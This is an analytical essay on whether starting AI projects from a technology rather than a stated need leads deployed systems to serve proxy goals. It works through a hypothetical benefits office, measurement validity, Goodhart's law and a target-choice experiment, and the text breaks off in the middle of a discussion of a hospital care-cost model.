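# Technology-First and Need-First Scoping as a Source of Proxy Goals in Deployed AI

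## What it means to start from a technology or from a need

Scoping is the stage of an AI project at which people decide what a system is for, before anyone builds or buys it. Some projects start from a tool or a stock of data and look for a use. Others start from a need, meaning something that somebody lacks. A common worry is that starting from the tool leaves organisations with systems that optimise for a measurable stand-in for what people wanted. The worry also appears in official guidance. The US General Services Administration's guide *Identifying AI use cases in your organization* says that leaders, programme managers and developers too often create solutions for problems that do not exist. Whether starting from the technology produces stand-ins more often than starting from a need is an empirical question, and answering it requires careful definitions.

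### One office, three briefs

A hypothetical benefits office pays a rent supplement to low-income families, and its director wants eligible families to receive what the office owes them. Some families who qualify never apply. Others apply but get too little because a caseworker misread a payslip. A few get too much. The director asks for a one-page brief for an AI project.

The data team has ten years of case files and a licence for machine-learning software. Its brief is to use the case records to predict which claims carry high risk. The team asks what "risk" means only after it has the brief, and it settles on overpayment because reviewers have always recorded overpayments and little else about how claims turn out. The project becomes a search for overpaid families. Nobody decided to exclude families who never applied, but the project misses them because they aren't in the files.

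If the office had started from the need, its brief might have been to get every qualifying family the full supplement within a month of qualifying. That brief names no technology, so the office would have to compare possible ways to meet it, such as a shorter form, a monthly match against tax records, or a model that predicts which non-applicants qualify. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) urges public agencies to make this comparison before they develop or buy an AI system, but finds very little guidance on how to do it.

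The finance department would write a third brief, to cut the cost of the supplement by four per cent by next spring. People often confuse this with the other two. It begins with a problem, so it looks like a need, and it may lead to the same overpayment model that the data team had in mind, so it looks like enthusiasm for technology. But a finance director with that target would be as happy with fewer staff or a stricter rule, and would drop the model if it did not pay for itself. If such an office later wrongs its claimants, that is mainly evidence about budget targets, and only doubtfully about technology.

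Technology-first scoping begins with a model, a tool or available data and then looks for a use. Need-first scoping begins with a stated need and uses it to decide whether and how to use AI. Savings-first scoping begins with a budget target. A proxy goal is the measurable outcome that a deployed system serves instead of the need. None of these leads to another by definition. A project can start from a need and still end up with a proxy goal, or start from a technology and happen to find a good use.

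### Whose need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a long dispute over whether "A needs X" is always incomplete until someone adds what X is for. "Mary needs a hat," for example, leaves out that she needs it to avoid sunburn. Brian Barry held that every claim of need works this way, so only the ends matter. David Wiggins replied that some needs, such as food, already contain their purpose, because a person without them comes to harm. Barry's reading is nearly always the right one for project briefs, where a claim like "the office needs a chatbot" is incomplete until someone adds what the chatbot is for.

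In scoping, a need is therefore a change in the world that identifiable people want, stated without naming a technology. The people must be identifiable because at least four parties in the invented office want different things, and a brief could present any of these as "the need". The claimant wants the rent paid, the caseworker wants to spend fewer hours searching files, the agency wants to meet its service standard, and the supplier wants a sale. *Evaluating and prioritising AI projects*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes AI projects as problem-focused rather than technology-focused. The problem it refers to is a "clear business challenge" and the result is business value, so the need is primarily the organisation's.

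Something similar happened in a real project at Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which planned an AI assistant to help its pay staff work through a backlog of cases more than a year old. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, a questionnaire for federal projects that automate decisions, PSPC named as clients both the compensation agents who work on the cases and the public servants whose pay had gone wrong. The agents had told the department that looking up information by hand was a main obstacle. As evidence of progress, the department reported that agents were spending on average 22 per cent less time on one type of case. This helps the agents, and it also helps the public servants if the agents use the spare time to close more cases and close them correctly, but handling time doesn't measure either.

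Even one party's need has several readings. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, separated four that administrators and researchers used:

- normative need, where an expert lays down a standard and finds that someone falls short of it;
- felt need, which people report when somebody asks them;
- expressed need, where people act on what they feel and demand the service;
- comparative need, where people resemble those who receive a service but go without it.

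The families who qualify for the supplement and never apply can be in need by every one of Bradshaw's four definitions except expressed need. Bradshaw used the non-take-up of means-tested benefits as an example of this, and listed stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures and ignorance of the service among the possible causes. An office whose files begin with an application records little besides expressed need, so a project that starts from those files has already picked one of the four definitions, probably without noticing. At its worst, technology-first scoping closely resembles what Bradshaw called "service-oriented service", which is supply that meets no need under any definition. Bradshaw found examples among outdated charities that bought farthing candles for old ladies when they might have paid electricity bills.

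Who writes the need down also matters. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and Britain how many extra wrongful rejections they would accept in exchange for faster decisions by an AI program. In the British study, about half of the 1,462 participants received Universal Credit, a state benefit. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program), claimants were on average 5.7 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. Non-claimants who tried to predict claimants' answers overestimated that willingness by 4.2 points, even when offered money for a correct guess. Claimants predicting non-claimants' answers were off by 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from no error. There was no credible sign that non-claimants predicted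 better if they knew a claimant or had once claimed another benefit. These differences are small and concern hypothetical choices, and they don't show that officials badly misread the people they serve, but they all lean towards more automation than claimants want.

Asking claimants is the obvious remedy, although they will disagree among themselves. In *The Struggle over Needs* (1989), the philosopher Nancy Fraser accepted that every interpretation of people's needs comes from an interested position, but held that some are better than others. She would judge them by how inclusive and equal the discussion behind them was, and by whether acting on them puts some groups at a disadvantage to others. An office can apply both tests to a brief before it chooses a technology.

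### What a model learns to predict

Many of these systems are built with supervised learning, in which a program finds regularities in past cases with known outcomes and uses them to predict the outcomes of new cases. The inputs are called features. In the invented office, they are household size, rent, reported income, and months since the last review. The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict is the target variable, and its value in a single case is that case's label, for example "yes, a reviewer found an overpayment". To check the model, developers train it on some of the past cases and compare its predictions with the labels on the rest, which are called held-out data. A model that has only memorised its training cases will do badly on these. A good score on held-out data therefore shows only that the model can predict the target variable in cases like those on file.

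Often the outcome people care about has not been recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a school that wants "academic success" and uses graduation as a proxy, and a hospital that wants "quality of care" and uses readmissions. In such cases, the standard procedure in social science is to decide what to measure, design a test for it, and then collect the data. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the work of data scientists, who often have to start from whatever data exist. This complicates the distinction between starting points, because a project with a sound need-first brief may still become data-led when somebody has to choose a target variable.

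Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, put the situation into symbols for an experiment on how people choose targets:

- Y* is the outcome that people want to know about, which the data set lacks.
- U = {U₁, …, Uₘ} is the set of outcomes that the data set does contain.
- Y = g(U) is the proxy target, a target variable that someone constructs from the recorded outcomes to stand in for Y*.
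- f is the model, which predicts Y from the features X.

Let Y* be 1 when the office owes a family money, and 0 otherwise. Suppose U consists of four yes-or-no fields: whether the office granted the claim, whether a reviewer found an overpayment, whether a reviewer found an underpayment, and whether the family won an appeal. The function g is whatever rule turns these fields into one target. If the team may use any single field or join any two with "or", it has 4 + 6 = 10 candidate targets.

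Developers can train and score f because the files contain both X and Y, but as Guo and colleagues point out, they cannot train or score g because the files do not contain Y*. Each of the ten candidates would have a held-out score, but none of the scores would measure how far that candidate is from Y*.

Suppose 1,000 families in the district qualify. Of these, 700 apply, but 100 of them get too little. The other 300 never apply, so Y* = 1 for 400 families. Reviewers, who see only a fraction of the files, have found 40 of the underpayments. If the team chooses "a reviewer found an underpayment" as its target and f predicts it perfectly, the model picks out those 40 families and no others. It is 100 per cent accurate on that target but finds only a tenth of the families who are missing money. The target's predictability (the accuracy with which a model can predict it from the available data)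 is perfect, but its validity (how well it represents the thing it stands for) is very poor.

Y* is absent from the data set, but the office could still observe it. It could draw 300 addresses at random, send someone to work out what each household should receive, and compare that with what the household gets. This costs money, and a team whose model scores well on held-out data has little reason to ask for such a survey.

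One part of the problem can be checked with less effort. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) starts from the same set-up and adds a quantity that the model is not supposed to predict, such as the claimant's race. After calibrating the predictions to each outcome, the evaluator compares the model's expected error on this quantity with its expected error on every acceptable proxy. Unless the error on the forbidden quantity is reliably larger in each comparison, the developers have not established that the model predicts what they intended. The test can catch a model that predicts the wrong thing if someone thought to name that thing. In the invented office, where "a reviewer found an underpayment" is the only acceptable proxy, the perfect model makes no errors on that proxy, so it would pass easily while 360 families were still short of money. Coston states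 that the method does not test other aspects of validity.

A proxy goal can come from a proxy target, a written rule or a performance measure. An office that buys a ready-trained model, such as a general-purpose chat assistant, may never choose a target variable. But if it judges the assistant by minutes saved per letter, that measure becomes the proxy goal.

### Three tests for a causal claim

Finding a technology-first project with a proxy goal is not hard. Showing that the starting point caused the proxy goal requires three further things.

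Classifying a project as technology-first or need-first requires a starting point that an outsider can observe independently of how the project turned out. Innovation researchers argued for decades over whether new products come from "technology push" or "demand pull", and had great difficulty identifying where a project began. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) quotes one team whose members gave each other the same facts, asked what the origin of the innovation was, and got different answers. Documents written before the target was chosen are better evidence than recollection. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments tick their reasons for automating from a list that includes reducing a backlog, lowering transaction costs and "use innovative approaches", and state whether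 they considered processes without automation. Such answers are useful but not decisive. On an earlier version of the form, Public Services and Procurement Canada ticked the backlog, better decisions and innovative approaches, and later gave high service costs as a consequence of not deploying the system. The form therefore shows traces of all three starting points (need, technology and cost) without ranking them, and the people who completed it had an interest in justifying the project.

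Someone also has to measure the gap between goal and need by observing Y*, at least for a sample of cases, and comparing it with a need that somebody wrote down in advance. Otherwise a critic can always describe a system's target as a poor substitute for something grander, and anyone can find a want to fit a project afterwards. Chidamber and Kon report a related complaint from the economists Mowery and Rosenberg, that the demand-pull studies confused limitless human wants with market demand.

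The effects of different starting points are also hard to compare. Need-first and savings-first teams often use the same sort of files as technology-first teams, and their systems may serve proxy goals just as often. Research on successful innovations found that attention to users mattered, but Chidamber and Kon thought this close to circular, since firms that ignore users seldom succeed. A collection of AI scandals has the opposite bias because it is made up of failures. A fair comparison needs projects that are otherwise alike, because organisations that begin with a need may also have more money, better records or an easier problem.

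Few studies can meet all three conditions. A mathematical argument can prove that a gap opens under stated assumptions, but not how often real organisations satisfy them. Experimenters can assign the starting point at random, which gives them the comparison most other researchers lack, but usually with short tasks and participants who have little at stake. An observer who spends months with a team sees the starting point as it happens, but typically in one organisation with no comparison. Interviews cover more organisations but depend on what people remember, or will admit, about how a project began. Auditors with access to a model and its records can examine the gap directly, and field trials also show what happens to live cases. Official inquiries can obtain internal documents and so date the starting point, but governments tend to set them up after something has gone badly wrong, so the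 sample consists of failures. Trials of ready-made assistants have the clearest technology-first start, because the product exists before anyone in the office has named a use for it. They are weaker at measuring the gap, because an evaluator who has counted the minutes saved must still find out whether those minutes helped the people waiting on a decision.

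## Theory: how a convenient target departs from the need

For projects that train a model on past records, the case against technology-first scoping rests on three premises:

Premise 1: Technology-first teams choose a target variable by how well the available data lets a model predict it.

Premise 2: The predictability of a target is no guide to its validity.

Premise 3: No later check in the project measures validity.

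If all three are true, a technology-first team's choice of target is effectively random with respect to the need, and nothing later in the project corrects a bad choice. A team that chose its target for validity would do better on average, though many technology-first projects could still find good targets by luck.

Need-first scoping mainly affects Premise 1. The team asks which target would represent the need, much as the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson derive a specification from a requirement. Premise 2 doesn't change, because it concerns the data, and the team has the same files under either brief. Need-first scoping partly affects Premise 3. A written need gives an evaluator something to compare the system with, but somebody still has to pay for observations of Y*, the outcome that people want to know about and the files don't record.

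Premise 1 may also hold under a need-first brief, because the reasons for choosing a convenient target do not depend on how the project began. Experiments suggest that people drift towards predictable targets, and teams also have practical reasons to settle for a worse one. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and colleagues describe a data science director at an education company who considered predicting several outcomes at once because this would have been more valid. The director settled for one outcome because the code was simpler to maintain. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, add that people with a stake in public projects often prefer cheap solutions and easily measured targets.

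### Two targets for one need

700 families applied to the invented benefits office for the rent supplement. The office underpays 100 of them, so Y* is 1 for those 100 and 0 for the rest. The team has two candidate targets.

Target A is "a reviewer altered the award", which the files already record. Reviewers altered 100 awards, 40 because the family was getting too little and 60 for other reasons. Target B is "tax records show an underpayment". Checking all 700 families against tax records would flag 100, of whom 83 are underpaid. The office can afford to check only a sample, so it would still need a model to predict the result for everyone else.

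Let f be the model's prediction and Y the target it learned. Under a condition explained below,

corr(f, Y*) = corr(f, Y) × corr(Y, Y*).

The first factor on the right is predictability, which the team can estimate on held-out data. The second is validity, which the team can estimate only by observing Y*. From the counts above, validity is 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. Suppose the model reaches a correlation of 0.7 with A, because reviewers have regular habits, but only 0.5 with B.

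| Target | corr(f, Y) | corr(Y, Y*) | corr(f, Y*) | Underpaid families in a list of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a reviewer altered the award | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | about 32 |
| B: tax records show an underpayment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | about 49 |

Model A scores higher on the test, but model B finds more underpaid families. The last column shows how many each model would find in a list of 100 families for a caseworker to call. On A's list, about 74 families had their awards altered. Two in five altered awards were underpayments, which gives 30 underpaid families, and one in ten of the remaining 26 is underpaid, which adds two or three. A random list would contain about 14, so a team that compared A only with chance would be satisfied with it.

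The condition is that f is related to Y* only through Y. To see where it enters, put all three variables on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and split two of them into a part that moves with Y and a remainder:

f = corr(f, Y) × Y + v

Y* = corr(Y, Y*) × Y + u

Multiplying these and taking the average gives the product of the two correlations plus the average of u × v. If the remainders are uncorrelated, that last term is zero. Otherwise it equals

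r × √(1 − corr(f, Y)²) × √(1 − corr(Y, Y*)²),

where r is the partial correlation, meaning the correlation between f and Y* that is left after allowing for Y.

Real models will often break the condition, and some will perform better as a result. The model for A might learn that reviewers alter the awards of families with irregular wages. Such families may also be underpaid more often when no reviewer has opened their file, so the model would find some underpaid families that reviewers missed. For A the extra term is about 0.68 × r, and A would match B if its r reached 0.28 while B's stayed at zero. But r can also be negative, and nobody can estimate it without observing Y*.

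Premise 2 is also less secure than it looks, because whether predictability misleads a team depends on which kind of error dominates its records. If clerks mistype a field at random, it becomes both harder to predict and less valid, so the test score helps the team avoid a bad target. Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues observe that proxies often record how an institution responded. Admission to intensive care, for instance, depends on free beds as well as on how ill the patient is. An institution's habits show up throughout its records, which can make its responses easier to predict than the condition they stand for.

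The choice of target can matter a good deal even when the possible targets come from similar records. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite work on US tax audits, which fell disproportionately on low-income taxpayers although high earners misreported more. Predicting the amount of misreported income instead of the probability of misreporting spread audits much more equitably, without any explicit fairness rule.

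### Whether a target measures what it stands for

Social scientists had methods for examining the second factor long before machine learning. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these methods to computer science. It distinguishes a construct, such as teacher effectiveness or risk of reoffending, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the rule people use to infer it from what they can observe. The paper argues that many harms from computer systems come from treating the two as the same.

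A measure should first be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Human Rights Watch's reporting on Universal Credit, the British benefit. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window that started when the claim did. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefit. The developers could have found this problem by moving the window and checking whether the result changed.

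Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Applied to "a reviewer altered the award" as a stand-in for underpayment, they are:

- face validity, whether the measurements look plausible, as these do at first sight;
- content validity, whether the target covers the whole construct and nothing else, which this one doesn't, since it misses underpayments that no reviewer found and includes 60 alterations of other kinds;
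- convergent validity, whether it agrees with measures of the same thing that somebody has already validated;
- discriminant validity, whether it also tracks things it shouldn't, such as how often a family contacts the office;
- predictive validity, whether it predicts related outcomes that are not part of it, such as rent arrears;
- hypothesis validity, whether it bears out well-founded expectations, for instance that irregular wages lead to more mistakes;
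- consequential validity, what happens to people when an office acts on the measurements.

A model can score well on held-out data and still lack predictive validity. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra care. The model predicted future care costs as a proxy for care needs. At similar predicted costs, Black patients were sicker than white patients, because Black patients with the same needs had cost less to treat in the past. Only 18 per cent of the patients the model selected were Black. A comparison with health records revealed this disparity, which a test against recorded costs would not have shown.

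Convergent validity can mislead when two measures share the same proxy. Two models that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree for that reason, so their agreement is not evidence that either measures crime.

An office that buys a ready-trained model can ask the same questions about the measure it uses to judge the product. *Position* (2025) applies these aspects of validity to evaluating generative AI, and points out that people left out of the early work of defining a concept may feel excluded even if consulted later.

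### How past decisions distort the records

Jacobs and Wallach's questions can show that a target is poor without showing how it became so. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain the causes in *Ground(less) Truth*. Like Guo and colleagues, they separate the rule that turns recorded outcomes into a target, which they call the measurement model, from the model that predicts the target. Every project has a measurement model, although a team that adopts a column from a database has chosen one without discussion. The paper then traces several ways the recorded outcome can come to differ from Y*.

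Measurement error is a systematic difference between the outcome people want to know about and the one recorded. Coston gives the example of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccuracy as a proxy. This put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which you ask what would still worry you if the model predicted its target perfectly. A perfect model of inaccurate claims would still flag people who had made honest mistakes on the form.

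The records also reflect earlier decisions. Suppose the benefits office wants to send housing advisers to families who would otherwise fall behind with the rent. Last year, advisers visited 80 of 100 families with irregular wages. Four of those 80 fell behind, as did 10 of the 20 who were not visited. The group's recorded rate of falling behind is therefore 14 per cent, but its rate without visits appears to be 50 per cent. Another 100 families had steady wages and received no visits, and 20 of them fell behind. A model trained on all 200 cases will rank the families with steady wages as the greater risk, at 20 per cent against 14. If the office follows this ranking, advisers will stop visiting the families they were helping. The model would still pass a test on held-out cases, because those cases contain the same pattern.

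Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, state the problem formally. Let T be 1 if a family received a visit and 0 if it did not, and let Y(0) be what would happen to the family without one. The office wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without a visit given the features X. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under last year's visiting habits. Under certain assumptions,

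E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0],

so the team can reach the right quantity by training only on families whom nobody visited. The main assumptions are that visited and unvisited families with the same recorded features would have fared alike without a visit, and that every kind of family had some chance of not receiving one. The first assumption fails if advisers chose whom to visit by something outside the files, such as a distressed phone call. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as confounding, which the usual statistical corrections cannot fully remove.

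Selective labels arise when an outcome is recorded only after one of the possible decisions. Courts, for example, can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if the defendants are released. The benefits office learns that an award was wrong only if a reviewer opened the file. If reviewers mostly opened long-standing claims, a model can learn little about new ones, and testing it on a held-out sample of reviewed files won't reveal the weakness. Reviewing a random sample of all files would reveal it, but would take reviewers away from claims they already suspect.

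A good statement of need can help prediction code account for the effects of past decisions, because it specifies the situation that the prediction is about. Zhang and Coston tested this by asking 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. When the request described only the setting and the data, the five newer models accounted for past decisions correctly in 23 per cent of child-welfare answers, 2 per cent of healthcare answers and 78 per cent of employment answers. Many answers mentioned the problem in prose but didn't fix it in the code. When they added a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when someone would use the predictions, the newer models accounted for past decisions correctly in 448 of 450 answers. With the same description, the six older models did so in only 51 to 57 per cent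 of answers.

This is encouraging for need-first scoping, but the description was more informative than most statements of need because it explained how the intervention had affected the outcomes. It also addressed only one defect. In the healthcare task, even a correct answer was a prediction of cost, which Zhang and Coston acknowledge is an imperfect proxy for health need.

### What optimisation adds

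So far, the relation between target and need has stayed fixed while a model learned the target. Once an organisation acts on a measure, the measure's relation to the need may weaken, a tendency known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If a measure is the goal plus random noise, the cases that score highest tend to be high in both the goal and the noise. If the goal and noise are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a case that scores m on the measure scores on average only m/2 on the goal. Stricter selection still improves the goal, but by less than the measure suggests. *Embedded Agency* treats this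 as the easiest form of Goodhart to correct, because one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. But the correction requires some idea of how large the noise is, which an office that has never observed Y* does not have.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the measure's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Gaps in a family's wage record might generally indicate irregular work and a miscalculated award, while the longest gaps occur because families have moved away. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades though they have learned nothing new. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people exploit the measure for their own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the possibly apocryphal story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people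 bred cobras to collect it. Reviewers who earned a bonus for each altered award could similarly make trivial corrections.

The regressional and extremal forms require only selection, so a model that ranks families is enough to produce them. The other forms require someone to intervene or respond, so they depend more on how an office manages its staff and treats its claimants than on how it trained the model.

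El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure too far can be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the tails are long, meaning that very large gaps are not vanishingly rare. A small validation sample could easily contain no extreme cases, so an office would have trouble using one to tell whether the tails are long.

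### Objectives that leave things out

The strongest formal result is a theorem about objectives that omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives an AI agent a fixed objective that includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the agent can keep raising the attributes in its objective only by taking resources from the omitted ones.

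Their example is a recommendation system whose total value is the sum of four attributes, namely advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Its objective includes only revenue and engagement. As these rise, the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and anyone who evaluated the system at that point would call it a success. But the system keeps raising revenue and engagement, because its objective is still improving, until each is about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

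The general theorem has two main conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, an agent that optimises its objective completely can leave the person below any chosen level of utility. The first condition is also necessary for such a guarantee to cover every incomplete objective.

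This model fits a one-off classifier poorly. Training adjusts the classifier to fixed records and changes nothing in the world until somebody acts on a prediction. The benefits office may have only enough staff to call 100 families, so nobody carries the optimisation to its limit. Some omitted attributes also cannot fall far enough to be catastrophic, though losing a supplement can lead to eviction. The theorem better fits systems that act continuously on a fixed objective, such as the recommender, or an office that retrains its model every month and cuts whatever its performance measure leaves out.

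*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result for agents that make a sequence of decisions. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can get any more. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for staying at an intermediate step, the best policy under the objective is to stay there forever. A small error in the objective can cause a large failure, but only where the agent can keep collecting the intermediate reward.

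Neither result favours need-first scoping as such. "The full supplement within a month" is also an incomplete objective, since it omits privacy and the caseworkers' time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either preventing the agent from changing attributes it has no instructions about or repeatedly revising the objective. They prove that small improvements in the objective are real improvements if the objective contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and if the agent wastes nothing. After those small improvements, someone has to reassess which attributes the objective should contain. A need-first team may be better placed to choose them, but it loses the guarantee if it never revisits its brief.

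### What theory cannot settle

Premise 3 is false as a statement about what is possible. Teams can test a model against several proxies, or work out how wrong a proxy could be before the conclusion changes, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends. They can also use outside records. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how researchers compared risk scores from a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with injuries recorded at a children's hospital. These checks give evidence about validity but don't fully measure it. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) still lists measuring whether a technical objective matches a policy goal as an unsolved problem for most uses of AI.

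It is unclear whether teams make such checks. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of predictive models, and in 66 of them the researchers treated the proxy and the real target as the same thing. This is striking because researchers have more time for such questions than most project teams, but it is little evidence of what public agencies do before they deploy a system.

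The other two premises are also claims about frequency. Nobody can deduce how often technology-first teams choose the target based on test scores, or how often the predictable targets in real files are the invalid ones.

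## Experiments that change the target and hold the rest fixed

If people choose a target by how well a model can predict it, making the test scores more or less visible should change their choice. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving people a data set, a stated goal and a tool that trained a model on whatever target they picked. An older comparison from an American hospital shows how the choice of target affects which people a model selects.

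### Fifty-five targets and four rankings

The participants were 48 science and engineering students, all of whom had taken at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. Thirty-three had applied it to a real problem. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic and did two tasks. In one, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring.

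The data for each task had ten yes-or-no survey answers that could serve as targets. For mental health, these ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand washing. Participants could use one answer or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates (10 single answers and 45 pairs). When they picked a candidate, the tool trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases the model finds. The researchers asked participants to consider both sensitivity and relevance to the goal, but did not tell them how to weigh the two. Here, sensitivity measures a target's predictability, and relevance is a judgment of its validity.

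The tool had four interfaces:

- no recommendations, where participants built and tested targets by hand and saw the model's performance but no relevance score;
- relevance first, which listed the most relevant candidates at the top and showed a model's sensitivity only when someone opened a candidate;
- performance first, which listed the most predictable candidates at the top and showed no relevance score;
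- both criteria, which showed both scores and put at the top the candidates that no alternative could beat on one criterion without doing worse on the other.

Each participant used two of the four interfaces, one per task, so 24 people used each interface. A language model scored relevance by comparing the wording of a target with that of the goal.

People who saw performance first, or who had no recommendations, chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. A dash means Guo and colleagues report no effect size.

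| Comparison | More predictable by | Less relevant by (language model's scores) | Less relevant by (participants' own judgments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance first, against relevance first | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| Performance first, against both criteria | 1.13 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| No recommendations, against relevance first | – | 1.14 | – |
| No recommendations, against both criteria | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.75 |

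These are large effects. If relevance scores are roughly normally distributed, a g of 1.33 means that the average performance-first choice was less relevant than about nine in ten relevance-first choices. The pattern was the same in a further analysis that accounted for each person using two interfaces. In that analysis, people without recommendations also chose more predictable targets than people who saw relevance first (p = 0.007).

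The researchers also traced every candidate target participants looked at. On average, people without recommendations began with highly relevant targets and drifted towards more predictable ones. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias, the tendency to favour a target that a model predicts well even when it fits the goal poorly. People who saw relevance first drifted too, but stopped at a higher level of relevance. People who saw performance first moved towards more relevant targets, but stayed among the very predictable ones.

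Participants don't seem to have noticed. Under all four interfaces, they rated their final choice as "moderately relevant" on average and reported giving the two criteria similar weight. One described changing a choice after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, then thinking of a reason the new target could be relevant after all. If this is common, asking a team to justify its target afterwards will reveal few targets chosen this way.

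Showing relevance scores countered the drift without slowing people down. Users of the interface with both criteria took 286 seconds on average, compared with 402 without recommendations, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098). They also looked at fewer distinct candidates, 8.5 compared with 14.8.

### How much the students' choices prove

The relevance result is partly circular, because Guo and colleagues graded the final choices with the same scores that two of the interfaces displayed, and people who can see a score tend to do well on it. Two checks partly address this. Before the main study, four students compared pairs of targets, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other on mental health, and better on academic performance. The researchers also recalculated relevance from the participants' own judgments of such pairs (last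 column of the table), and the effects shrank by a third or more. Performance first still differs clearly from both interfaces that showed relevance. The gap between no recommendations and both criteria has a p-value of 0.066, so the evidence that people drift without prompting is weaker than the evidence that a performance ranking pushes them.

The conflict between relevance and predictability was also deliberate. The mental health answers already showed it, and Guo and colleagues picked ten that spread evenly over the range of sensitivity. They couldn't find a similar set for academic performance, so they reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the least predictable answer. A participant who chose "cannot master the skills taught in class" was therefore predicting the answer to a mental health question. This is a reasonable way to study how people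 handle such a conflict, but it provides no evidence of how often one occurs in real files.

The drift may not have been a mistake. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis. Clinicians would most like a warning 12 hours ahead, but a model that predicts it three or six hours ahead may be more useful because it is reliable. As the correlation example in the previous section implies, giving up some validity can be worthwhile if predictability rises enough. Nobody in the experiment observed which students were really in trouble, so nobody can calculate whether the drifting participants would have found more or fewer of them. A high sensitivity score is also easy to get, because sensitivity ignores false alarms and a model that flagged every student would score 100 per cent.

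The participants were students who had at most 15 minutes per task and did not have to use their models afterwards. Guo and colleagues accept that experts may have a firmer idea of a useful target and pay less attention to the scores. They also suggest that slow testing might keep people among the relevant candidates they think of first. If so, automated modelling tools and AI coding assistants would be a risk because they speed up testing. This is a conjecture, since every participant had a fast tool.

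The experiment's main limitation for the question of starting points is that the researchers varied the tool's ranking but not the project's starting point. All 48 participants received a stated need, a data set and the assumption that the office would use a model. A direct test would randomise the brief, asking some people to find students who need therapy by any means and others to find a use for the survey. Of the four groups, the one without recommendations most resembles an ordinary need-first team with a fast modelling tool. Its members started among the relevant targets, as a need-first team should, and then moved away from them. The experiment therefore gives Premise 1 some support as a description of people in general, but weakens the idea that writing down the need protects a team from what the premise describes.

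### One hospital's patients under three targets

A relevance score based on wording would have helped little with the care-cost model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, because future cost looked relevant to care needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this commercial model with access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' health records. The inputs were a year of insurance claims and excluded the patient's race. The scores were used to select patients for extra care, a care-management programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th percentile.

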